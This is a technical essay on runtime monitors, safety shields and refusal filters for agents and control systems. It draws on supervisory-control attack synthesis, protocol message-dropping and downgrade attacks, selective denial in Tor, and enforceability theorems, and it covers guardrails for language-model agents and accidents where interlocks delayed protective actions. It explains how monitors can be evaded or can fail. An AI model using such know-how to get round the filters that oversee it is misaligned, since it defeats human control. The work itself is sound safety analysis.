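Control theorists have studied attackers who can disable events. *Synthesis of Successful Actuator Attackers on Supervisors* (Lin, Thuijsman and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between a supervisor and the plant. The attacker reads each command from the supervisor and, for certain events, can change "enabled" to "disabled" or the reverse before the command reaches the plant. It tries to cause a damaging run that the supervisor would have prevented. The supervisor halts the system as soon as it observes something that should have been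 impossible.

Enabling a forbidden event is therefore risky, since the supervisor may see the event happen. Disabling a permitted event carries no such risk, because the supervisor observes only that the event has not happened yet, as it would if the plant were slow. Lin and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the system has deadlocked.

They write that in many cases an attacker can succeed only by disabling events, because it does not see everything that happens. Suppose that enabling some event causes damage after one history but merely exposes the attacker after another. If the attacker cannot tell the two histories apart, it cannot safely enable the event. But if it can disable another event that occurs only in the second history, it can prevent that history and then attack safely.

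Lin and colleagues do not prove this claim. Their main theorem covers a case where the attacker does not need to disable events. They assume that the supervisor and the attacker can each observe every event they can disable or tamper with. Two histories that look the same to the attacker then contain the same attackable events, so the attacker cannot prevent one by disabling events without also preventing the other. Under these assumptions, a successful attack exists exactly when there is one that only enables events.

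In this model, disabling events can never cause the damage on its own, because the supervisor by definition doesn't permit the damage, so the attacker must at some point enable a forbidden event. Disabling can still make the attack more likely to succeed in a given run, by steering the system towards states where the attacker can cause damage. Lin and colleagues leave this kind of attack to future work. But if the supervisor already permits a harmful run, the attacker may not need to enable anything.

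### Dropping messages

An attacker who controls a network channel can block messages by dropping them. Many such attackers can also forge messages, which a block-only filter cannot do, so the two abilities need to be considered separately.

Matsui and Lafortune (2021), in *Synthesis of Winning Attacks on Communication Protocols using Supervisory Control Theory*, treat the attacker as a supervisor. The plant is the whole communication system, and the marked states are those in which the protocol has failed. A nonblocking supervisor is then an attacker that can still make the protocol fail, whatever has happened so far. Standard supervisory control algorithms either compute such an attacker or show that none exists. Dropping a packet corresponds to disabling an event, while forging one requires adding transitions to the model.

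Matsui and Lafortune apply this to the Alternating Bit Protocol, a simple scheme for sending messages over an unreliable channel, and to the way TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, opens a connection. In one of the TCP attacks, the attacker tries to make computer B record an open connection to computer A while A's side is closed. When B sends a request to connect, the attacker forges A's reply. The attacker must also drop any connection request from A, because sending one takes A out of its closed state. They find that if the attacker cannot drop A's request, no attack strategy can ensure that a win always remains possible.

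That attack thus requires both dropping and forging. So does their attack on message delivery in the Alternating Bit Protocol, where the attacker drops the first genuine packet and sends a fake one in its place. Every example run across their nine set-ups contains a forged packet, and in four set-ups the attacker disables nothing.

*Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (Ginesin, von Hippel and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tests the effect of dropping messages separately from other faults. The tool, Tofu, adds to a protocol model a component that can drop up to a set number of messages, then searches every possible run for a violation. Separate components replay old messages or change their order. The paper's simplified model of TCP satisfies six properties when the channel is perfect, but dropping a single message is enough to violate five of them.

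One of the five is a safety property, which forbids a connection that is open at only one end. If the attacker drops A's message closing the connection, A eventually times out and closes anyway, but B's end stays open. Matsui and Lafortune's attacker reached this bad state with a forgery, but here one refusal is enough. Ray's result does not apply, as with the draining water tank, because the property concerns the states of the two computers.

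The sixth property, that nobody can bypass the opening handshake, still holds. Real TCP is also much more robust than the model. Ginesin and colleagues deliberately left out retransmission and sequence numbers, which they expect to mitigate the attacks.

### Choosing the fallback

Retrying protects against lost messages, but it can help an attacker if the second attempt differs from the first. Until the mid-2010s, web browsers commonly retried failed secure connections with an older version of the encryption protocol, because some outdated servers could not handle newer ones. An attacker on the network could drop the first attempts to make the browser propose an old version with known weaknesses. The POODLE attack, published in 2014, used this to downgrade browsers to SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996. The attacker could force the downgrade just by dropping messages, but had to do more to exploit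 the weakness.

The browser behaves like the agent that never repeats a refused option, but it tries its options in a fixed order. If it supports four versions and steps down one at a time, dropping three connections makes it propose the oldest. One remedy is to remove the old version from the browser. Another, which the internet's standards body adopted in 2015, is for the browser to label its retries. A server that supports a newer version than the one proposed in a labelled retry then rejects the connection, because something must have interfered with the earlier attempt.

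### Selective denial in anonymity networks

Anonymity networks such as Tor pass a user's traffic through several relays, usually three in Tor, so that nobody running just one relay can learn both who the user is and which site they are visiting. But someone who runs both the first and last relays can compare the timing of the traffic at each end and link the user to the site.

*Denial of service or denial of security?* (Borisov, Danezis and colleagues, 2007) shows that attackers can weaken anonymity by disrupting communication. When a message fails to arrive, the user has to send it again, which gives the attackers another chance to compromise the user's anonymity.

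The resampling formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an attacker runs 30 percent of the relays and users pick three relays at random for each attempt. The attacker holds both ends of 9 percent of paths (0.3²) and has no relays on 34.3 percent (0.7³). On the remaining 56.7 percent, it has at least one relay but cannot link the two ends. If its relays refuse to carry traffic on those paths, users retry until they get one of the other kinds. The attacker then holds both ends of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.343), or 21 percent, of the working paths. If it ran half the relays, refusing would raise its share from 25 to 67 percent.

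Borisov and colleagues also find that mix networks, in which each server shuffles messages before passing them on, fundamentally cannot tolerate a malicious majority. Normally, one honest server on a path is enough to hide who sent what, so longer paths are safer. But suppose that malicious servers, a share t of the total, drop every message whose path includes both honest and malicious servers. Among surviving paths of length n, the ratio of fully malicious to fully honest ones is (t/(1−t))ⁿ. Lengthening the path from three servers to ten therefore reduces the malicious share of surviving paths from 23 percent to 2 percent if t is 40 percent, but raises it from 77 percent to 98 percent if t is 60 percent.

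Tor has each user keep the same first relay for a long time, so users draw new ones less often. An attacker can force them to draw again by knocking honest first relays offline.

Users can also look for the refusals. *Securing Anonymous Communication Channels under the Selective DoS Attack* (Das and Borisov, 2011) proposes an algorithm for Tor that probes paths in two stages and filters out those that may be compromised. One failed connection reveals little, much as a single disabled event reveals nothing to the supervisor in Lin and colleagues' model. But to get the advantage calculated above, an attacker with 30 percent of the relays has to refuse more than half of all new paths, which is hard to hide.

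## Can a shield guarantee that the agent still reaches its goal?

A shield is a filter computed from a model of the environment and a formal requirement. If the requirement concerns only safety, the shield can guarantee that the agent always has a safe action left, but not that it finishes its task. To guarantee progress as well, the designer needs a model of how the agent can make progress and a shield that sometimes interferes with behaviour that breaks no rule. Both conditions follow from results about what filters can enforce.

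### What refusals can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asks which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Because such a monitor cannot see future steps, it has to intervene if the steps so far violate the policy, even if later steps could put things right, since the program might stop before taking them. Whenever it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Schneider concludes that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property. For example, it can stop a program from sending messages after reading a file, but it can't guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource.

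Unlike this monitor, a block-only filter lets the agent carry on after a refusal. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) shows that this doesn't change which properties can be enforced if the program might attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor has to pass on each acceptable action before it sees the next. Under those conditions, monitors that can suppress single actions and monitors that can only halt the program both enforce exactly the safety properties.

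The difference between blocking an action and halting the program matters when the monitor's designer knows which runs are possible. In one of their examples, a program always acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it. The operator wants to allow only one use. A filter can block the second use and let the program continue to the release, whereas a monitor that halts the program at the second use leaves the resource locked.

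Ray gives a version of the limit for tool-using agents, based on two requirements. A filter is sound if the actions that go through always obey the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets every action through unchanged whenever the agent's proposals obey the policy. Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that the filter gets correct answers to the questions it asks about each action, such as whether an email contains personal data. A filter can then enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the filter's memory is sufficient to recognise bad prefixes. (The policy must also allow at least one run.)

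One direction of the proof is simple. The filter tracks the run so far and blocks exactly the actions that would complete a bad prefix.

For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x violates it even though no finite beginning of x is a bad prefix, meaning that each beginning could still continue into an acceptable run. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, transparency requires the filter to allow each one, because the run up to and including that action is not a bad prefix. The filter therefore allows all of x, and the policy is violated. Ray shows that this result holds even if the filter can make random decisions or substitute actions.

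Ray's Proposition 1 illustrates the limit with the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the filter must immediately allow or block it. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the policy is violated and the payment can't be undone. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that would have followed the policy by confirming afterward.

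A filter that refuses all payments satisfies this policy, but it is not transparent. Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, and warns that this can have serious adverse consequences. In the extreme case, the stricter policy forbids every run.

### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes edit automata, which are monitors that can insert actions as well as suppress them. An edit automaton can hold back a payment while the program carries on as if the payment had gone through, then release it when the program confirms. The same method works for any policy that meets three conditions: an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are, a program can check finite runs against the policy, and doing nothing is acceptable.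 These policies include every safety property that meets the last two conditions, and some liveness properties.

The method fails if the program needs the action's real effect before it can continue. For example, Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to really send it. Ray's model rules out holding actions back for a similar reason, because each allowed action takes effect immediately and cannot be undone.

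Even where holding back the payment works, the monitor cannot make the program confirm. If the program never confirms, the policy is satisfied but the supplier is never paid.

### Deadlines

Some safety properties are also beyond a monitor that can only refuse. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, much as control theorists separate controllable from uncontrollable events. A clock tick is only observable. They compare two policies:

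- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver on every request within three time units.

Both are safety properties, since each violation happens at a definite moment. A monitor can enforce the first by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed, but it cannot enforce the second. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the policy still holds, so the monitor must not have intervened. The monitor can't block the next tick, which violates the policy.

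The exact condition that Basin and colleagues derive is a stronger form of safety, in which the action that completes a violation must always be one the monitor can prevent. If a finite automaton describes the policy, an algorithm can check this condition, though the problem is PSPACE-complete.

A task deadline such as "finish by Friday" is therefore no easier to enforce by refusals than "finish eventually". The monitor could refuse every request that the system might not serve in time, but it would then also refuse some that the system would have served.

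### How a shield is built

A monitor that checks only whether the next action breaks a rule can intervene too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield avoids this problem by planning ahead with a model. They construct one as follows:

1. Write the safety requirement as an automaton that enters an error state when something violates the requirement.
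2. Write a second automaton for what the environment might do. It can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment can do.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment chooses an observation, the agent chooses an action, and both automata move.
4. Compute the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
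5. In each state of the winning region, after each observation, allow exactly the actions that lead to another state in the region.

Step 4 usually works by repeated deletion, like the algorithm for nonblocking supervisors in the second section. Here the program deletes the error state, then any state in which some observation leaves the agent with no action that leads to a remaining state.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to one litre flows out, and one to two litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states.

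The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow could bring the tank to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank before the agent is allowed to open it again. The shield blocks both actions even though neither breaks a rule immediately.

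### Offering a list or correcting a choice

When the tank is nearly empty, it matters whether the shield lists the safe actions in advance or corrects an unsafe choice. The list then contains only "open", which keeps the tank from running dry only if the agent chooses it. A reinforcement learner picks an action from the list at every step, so in the model it always opens the valve. A language-model agent might propose nothing while the tank drains, but a correcting shield would open the valve itself.

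The correcting shield can be added to a trained agent that doesn't know about it. But the replacement action may suit the task badly, because Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield substitute any safe action. They therefore suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield takes the first safe action in the ranking, and chooses one of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe. If the agent ranks every action, the result is the same as with a block-only filter and an agent that never repeats a refused proposal.

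### Why a safe action always remains

The shield's correctness follows from the definition of the winning region. The run starts in the region, and the shield allows only actions that keep it there, so the run never reaches the error state. For every state in the region and every observation, at least one action keeps the run in the region, because otherwise the environment could force an error and the state would not be in the region. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty, so the shield cannot cause a deadlock.

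Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the environment automaton permits some finite sequence of events afterwards that leads to an error, whatever the agent does. Some environment that fits the automaton produces this sequence with nonzero probability, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety there.

This kind of minimality depends on the model. The shield would refuse the action even if the real environment produced the bad sequence very rarely or never. A coarser model therefore leads to more refusals. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on.

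Combining shields can still leave the agent with no allowed action, as the two release filters did in the second section. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) therefore requires combined shields to share at least one allowed action in every state.

Brorholt and colleagues also describe a case where no shield can keep a car safe against everything the other cars might do. In a line of ten cars, each driver except the first has to stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car ahead. A car in the middle cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it. After a collision it stands still, so it can no longer avoid a collision with the car in front, which may reverse. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by first computing a shield for the last car, which guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead. They then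 compute the next car's shield on that assumption, and so on up the line.

### Why this does not ensure progress

The winning region contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whether or not it can still finish its task. The algorithm for nonblocking supervisors deletes states with no path to a marked state, but the algorithm that computes the winning region has no such step.

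Suppose a delivery robot comes to a door that opens only from the outside, with an empty storeroom behind it. The robot can stay in the storeroom forever without hurting anyone, so the shield lets it in, and the parcel is never delivered. Or suppose the only route to the customer crosses a road where, according to the model, a car may appear at any moment. The shield then keeps the robot on the kerb, where it can always wait safely. Even if a safe route exists, the robot may drive back and forth forever, like the delivery vehicle in the second section, and a safety shield won't block this because it is safe.

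A designer can include some progress towards the goal in the safety requirement. The 200-metre upper limit in the car example does this, because a car that parks while the one in front drives away will exceed it. The shield can then block the agent from standing still, but such a shield exists only if the agent can meet the requirement whatever the modelled environment does.

### When every action carries some risk

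In many environments no action is completely safe. If the model includes every conceivable accident, the winning region may be empty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes the probability of an accident for each action, assuming the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. In the experiments, this probability covers the next ten steps.

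Let v(a) be this probability for action a, and let v* be the lowest value among the available actions. The shield allows a if

δ · v(a) ≤ v*

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

Suppose an agent can turn left with a 20 percent risk of an accident, go straight with a 30 percent risk, or turn right with a 60 percent risk. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action with at most twice the lowest risk, so it blocks only the right turn. The safest action always passes this test, and Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield never introduces a deadlock. A shield with an absolute threshold of 10 percent would block all three actions and leave the agent stuck.

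The relative threshold sets no upper limit on the risk the agent takes, since even the safest action may be very dangerous. The risk calculation also assumes that the agent will make safe choices later, so an agent that keeps choosing the riskiest allowed action can have an accident with high probability.

Jansen and colleagues propose lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once the agent moves on. This trades some safety for progress, but it fails when some action, such as waiting, carries no risk. Then v* = 0, and the shield blocks every action with any risk until δ reaches 0, at which point it allows everything.

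Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player has to collect all the dots in a maze without being caught by ghosts. The table shows results over 300 games of training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

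In the small mazes the shield helped the player win, because being caught was the main obstacle to collecting the dots. In the largest maze it raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the player never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded before it can win.

A safety shield doesn't guarantee success, but it can make success much more likely when the task usually ends in an accident. In a simulated warehouse where a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with others, adding a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 percent to 71 percent.

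### Resting points in continuous control

Engineers use similar filters for robots and vehicles that move continuously. Many use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger and limits how fast it may approach. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimisation problem (a quadratic program) to find the safe control input that best serves the goal. These filters can adjust actions as well as block them, but the system can still get stuck.

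Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) show in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that this method can create resting points other than the goal, particularly at the edge of the unsafe region. They also derive conditions under which such a point is stable, meaning the system returns to it after a small disturbance. This can happen even in a linear system with a single convex obstacle.

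For example, suppose a robot always steers straight for its goal, but a long wall stands in the way. At the wall, the filter removes only the part of the robot's velocity that points into the wall, so the robot slides along it to the point nearest the goal. There, its velocity points directly into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If someone pushes the robot a little to one side, it slides back. The robot can also stop at a round pillar that is directly between it and the goal, but a slight push to one side sends it around.

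The filter keeps the robot from touching the wall, as intended. It didn't cause the missed delivery either, since the robot would have crashed without it. But each correction is based only on the present moment, and to get around the wall the robot would have to move away from its goal for a while.

Reis and colleagues propose an extended controller that avoids the resting points on the boundary. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, find that unwanted resting points can also lie inside the safe region. Their simple change to the controller removes all of these interior points and one type of boundary point, without new assumptions. It also makes the system converge to the goal when it starts close enough, but doesn't guarantee this from every starting point.

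### Shields that enforce liveness

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that enforces liveness as well as safety. It works with a trained agent that chooses its actions at random according to fixed probabilities. The requirement can be any property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can express, such as "never hit a wall, and keep returning to the charging station".

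A program first solves a game on a map of the environment's states and transitions. The result, called a strategy template, places three kinds of conditions on the agent's actions:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a "co-live" action only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to the states where a "live group" of actions is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

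For the charging requirement, a live group contains the actions that bring the robot closer to the station. The template turns a long-term goal into local obligations that the shield can track with counters.

While the agent runs, the shield adjusts the agent's action probabilities. It sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and lowers that of a co-live action each time the agent takes it. For a live group, it counts the agent's visits since the agent last took one of the group's actions, multiplies the count by an enforcement parameter γ, and adds the result to the probability of each action in the group. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

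Suppose a robot passes a junction where it turns towards the charging station 10 percent of the time and otherwise goes on working. Let γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.05. After n passes without charging, the chance that it turns is

(0.1 + 0.5n) / (1 + 0.5n)

as long as both options are above the threshold. This gives 55 percent after two passes and 85 percent after ten. After 34 passes, the probability of working has fallen to 5 percent, so the shield removes that option and the robot has to charge. Then the count starts again at zero.

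Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent always satisfies the requirement if it starts in a state from which it can do so. If the template relies on chance events in the environment, the agent satisfies the requirement with probability one.

This does not contradict Ray's theorem, because the shield is not transparent. It makes the robot charge by its 35th pass, even though waiting until the hundredth would violate no liveness property. In effect, the shield enforces a deadline, and meeting it repeatedly satisfies the liveness property. The shield can enforce this particular deadline because it counts the robot's own decisions instead of clock ticks.

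A block-only filter could produce the same probabilities by refusing at random, using the resampling formula from the previous section. After two passes without charging, the robot would average 5.5 proposals at the next junction, and after 34 passes it would average ten. So refusals can enforce progress, as long as the agent sometimes proposes the useful action and keeps proposing until the filter allows something. Anand and colleagues similarly assume that the agent gives every action some probability. If it doesn't, they suggest adding a small probability to each action.

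The more demanding assumption is that the shield has the correct transition graph, though it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the agent's rewards. A safety shield can use a model that includes too many possible events, because the extra events only make it more cautious. For liveness, a route that exists in the model but not in reality would make the guarantee false. Anand and colleagues say that a shield without the full graph would need a model that errs toward including too many transitions for safety and too few for liveness, and they leave this to future work.

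Anand and colleagues tested the method on 383 randomly generated grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide. A robot had learned to collect as much reward as possible, and the shield had to make it also keep visiting a separate region. Over 100,000 steps, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than a robot whose choices were only made more random, while earning a similar average reward. Raising γ led to more visits and less reward, especially when the region was far from the rewards. They could not compare the method with the most similar earlier shields because those tools were not accessible.

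They also point out that if the robot can get from every cell to every other, and gives every action some probability, it will keep visiting the region forever even without a shield, though extremely rarely. A guarantee that something happens "infinitely often" is therefore of little practical use unless it also specifies how often, which the operator can control with γ.

In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, though not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield could have prevented crashes but would have allowed a landing anywhere. Anand and colleagues added the requirement to land on the pad, using a grid to approximate the lander's continuous states. They published recordings of the landings, but no success rates.

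## When is refusing an action itself dangerous?

Refusing an action is dangerous when the action is protective, meaning that it would prevent harm already on its way. Examples include opening the inlet valve of a draining water tank, braking a car, rolling back a faulty software update, revoking a stolen password, raising an alarm and giving a patient a drug. If a filter blocks the action, the car keeps its speed, the faulty update keeps running, or the thief still has access, unless something else stops the harm.

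A filter can easily misclassify protective actions as harmful, because many protective actions look destructive in isolation. Revoking a password locks somebody out, and a rollback overwrites files. To classify these actions correctly, the filter also has to account for what happens if nobody acts.

### The condition for a safe refusal

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give a definition that helps here. An agent's safe set, like a shield's winning region, contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Let ℓ(s) be the distance between state s and failure, such as the metres to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is then

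V(s) = max over policies of (min over times t of ℓ(sₜ))

This is the closest the agent ever comes to failure if it does its best to stay away. The safe set contains the states where V(s) is at least zero, and a higher value means that more margin remains. (Pandya and colleagues define the safe set over the agent's estimate of the world, because a language model never observes the true state.)

A refusal is safe if every state the default action could lead to is in the safe set. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away is already outside the safe set, because it can't brake in time to avoid a crash.

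The condition also depends on what happens after the refusal. A state belongs to the safe set if some protective action is still available, but that action only helps if the agent proposes it and the filter allows it. If the filter blocks the car from braking now and at every later moment, the first refusal is already unsafe, however far away the wall is.

The same condition applies to software. In one of Pandya and colleagues' tests, an agent has to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout. For one starting cart, it has to remove five of the largest items, which is the most it can remove. If a refusal uses up one of those removals, the agent can no longer avoid overspending.

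### How long a car can wait to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), D = 40 m from an obstacle, and can brake at b = 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2b = 400 / 14 ≈ 28.6 m

That leaves 11.4 metres to spare, which the car covers in about 0.57 seconds. If the default action is to keep the same speed, a filter can safely block braking for only that long.

| Braking refused for | Distance left | Result |
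|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 30 m | stops 1.4 m short |
| 0.6 s | 28 m | hits at 2.8 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | hits at 11 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 10 m | hits at 16 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 0 m | hits at 20 m/s |

If the filter decides every tenth of a second and refuses the same proposed action each time, the first five refusals do no harm, but the sixth makes a collision unavoidable. An average false-block rate doesn't capture this, because it counts all six refusals equally.

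Delay alone can have the same effect as refusal. A filter that allows every action but takes 0.6 seconds to do so also causes the collision. The time to spare before braking must start is D/v − v/2b, where D is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration. At 10 m/s it would be 3.3 seconds, which is enough for a slow check and perhaps a second attempt, but at 24 m/s it would be zero.

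Whether retries help depends on why the filter made its mistake. Suppose it wrongly refuses 5 percent of braking requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of six in a row is about one in 64 million. If the error has a persistent cause, such as a faulty sensor or a badly written rule, every retry fails too, and the chance of a crash stays at 5 percent. Someone who could trigger refusals from outside, as the next section discusses, could cause a crash by doing so for only a fraction of a second.

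Even when a collision has become unavoidable, further refusals make it worse. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the accident report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's software suppressed braking for one second when it detected an emergency, meaning a situation that called for braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres.

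The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits, so the pause did not cause the collision, but it used up most of the time left for slowing down. The system was also not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car was doing 39 mph just before it hit her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have reduced this to about 35 mph under the software's limit on how abruptly it could brake, and to about 23 mph under the looser limit Uber adopted later.

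Other failures mattered more. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier positions each time. The operator had been streaming a television show and was looking down until about a second before the crash. Afterwards Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms at test speeds of up to 25 mph, which suggests the pause had prevented few of them at those speeds.

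Simulations can hide this kind of harm. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, a language model steers a simulated vehicle past obstacles. They compared several guardrails, including a version of the safety classifier LlamaGuard that they trained for this task. When it detects danger, it can only stop the run. It had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails because each run ended before the vehicle could crash, but a real vehicle at speed would still be moving after the guardrail intervened. The simulated vehicle also reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail.

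Letting the same classifier trigger a recovery instead of just a stop did not help much. It had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often intervened too late to steer away.

### The Warsaw landing

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. An A320 slows down on the ground mainly with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers rise from the wings and reduce their lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. The thrust reversers redirect air from the engines forwards.

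Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software kept them locked until it detected a landing. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions. The reversers opened only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that also depended on wheel speed.

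The flight recorders show what happened next.

| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right main gear touches down | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 3 | nose gear touches down | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
| 4 | pilots select full reverse thrust | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 9 | left main gear touches down | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 11 | spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
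| 14 | reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 31 | end of runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

The interlock blocked reverse thrust for about five seconds after the pilots selected it. The pilot flying had also tried the wheel brakes right after first contact, and when they didn't work he asked the other pilot to help. In the nine seconds before the left gear touched down, the aircraft covered more than a quarter of the runway and barely slowed. It then hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end of the runway. The other pilot and one passenger died.

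The crew could not override the lock. Its designers had in effect assumed that an aircraft on the ground would soon have its weight on both wheels. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculates that this was true up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. This aircraft came in 29 knots above the normal speed. Three seconds after first contact, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, leaving only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. The spoilers would have removed that lift and put weight on the wheels, but the software would not release them until there was weight on the wheels.

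The spoilers were also supposed to deploy if the wheels spun fast enough. But with so little weight on them, the worn tyres slid over the water instead of spinning up. The excess speed therefore kept both conditions from being met.

The official report attributes the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after they heard about windshear, a sudden change in the wind, near the runway. They had added speed to guard against it, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. Their instruments showed a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, but they did not react to it. They touched down late, and because they landed on one wheel to counter a crosswind, they wrongly believed the whole aircraft was down. They could still have taken off again. The investigators add that the aircraft's design limited the use of its brakes, and that its manual gave too little information about how extra speed lengthens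 a landing.

Leyman modelled the landing to see how much each factor mattered. Removing only the delay to the brakes and spoilers would have let the aircraft stop after 2,745 metres, just within the 2,830 metres Leyman takes as available. Flying at the manual's limits for speed and tailwind would have shortened the landing to 2,225 metres, and without the sliding tyres it would have been about 2,350 metres. In either of these last two cases, the interlock would have released the spoilers and reversers without the long delay. Leyman concludes that trying to single out one cause is not worthwhile.

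That is fair for the accident as a whole, but the refusal was clearly one of the causes, because on these figures the aircraft would have stopped in time without it. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw recommended that Airbus study an emergency way to use the spoilers and reversers without meeting the software's conditions.

### Why the interlock was there

On May 26, 1991, two years before the Warsaw accident, a thrust reverser opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767. According to *Boeing 767-300ER*, an accident history from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the left engine's reverser deployed at climb power about 15 minutes after take-off from Bangkok. It disrupted the airflow over the left wing, which lost about a quarter of its lift. The aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board. Wind-tunnel results suggested that the pilots could have recovered only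 by applying full corrective controls within four to six seconds.

Until then, the industry had thought such events were manageable. Crews had reported more than 100 thrust reversals in flight without serious control problems, and the 767 had passed a test with a reverser open, but only at low speed with the engine idling. On newer aircraft, the engines sat closer to the front of the wing, so at high speed and power the reversed air went over the wing instead of under it.

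No pilot had selected reverse thrust, and the investigators never identified the fault that opened the reverser. The 767 had two separate locks on its reversers, and the fault may have involved a safety feature that briefly opened one of them whenever a reverser had slipped slightly, so that hydraulic pressure could push it back. The investigators found that certain electrical faults during this process could have opened the other lock too. A component that acts on its own, like the forcing supervisors in the second section, can fail in ways that a component limited to refusing cannot.

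The Thai investigators asked the FAA to require better safeguards against thrust reversers deploying in flight. Letting pilots open the reversers at any time would have prevented the delay at Warsaw, but it would also have removed a protection against a much deadlier accident.

### A drug alert that worked too well

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a filter for this combination in a randomized trial published in 2010. The trial ran at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007 and included 1,981 clinicians.

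When a clinician in the intervention group tried to order one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the ordering system blocked the order. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still get the order through by a deliberately inconvenient procedure, in which they certified that the patient needed both drugs. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was the usual procedure.

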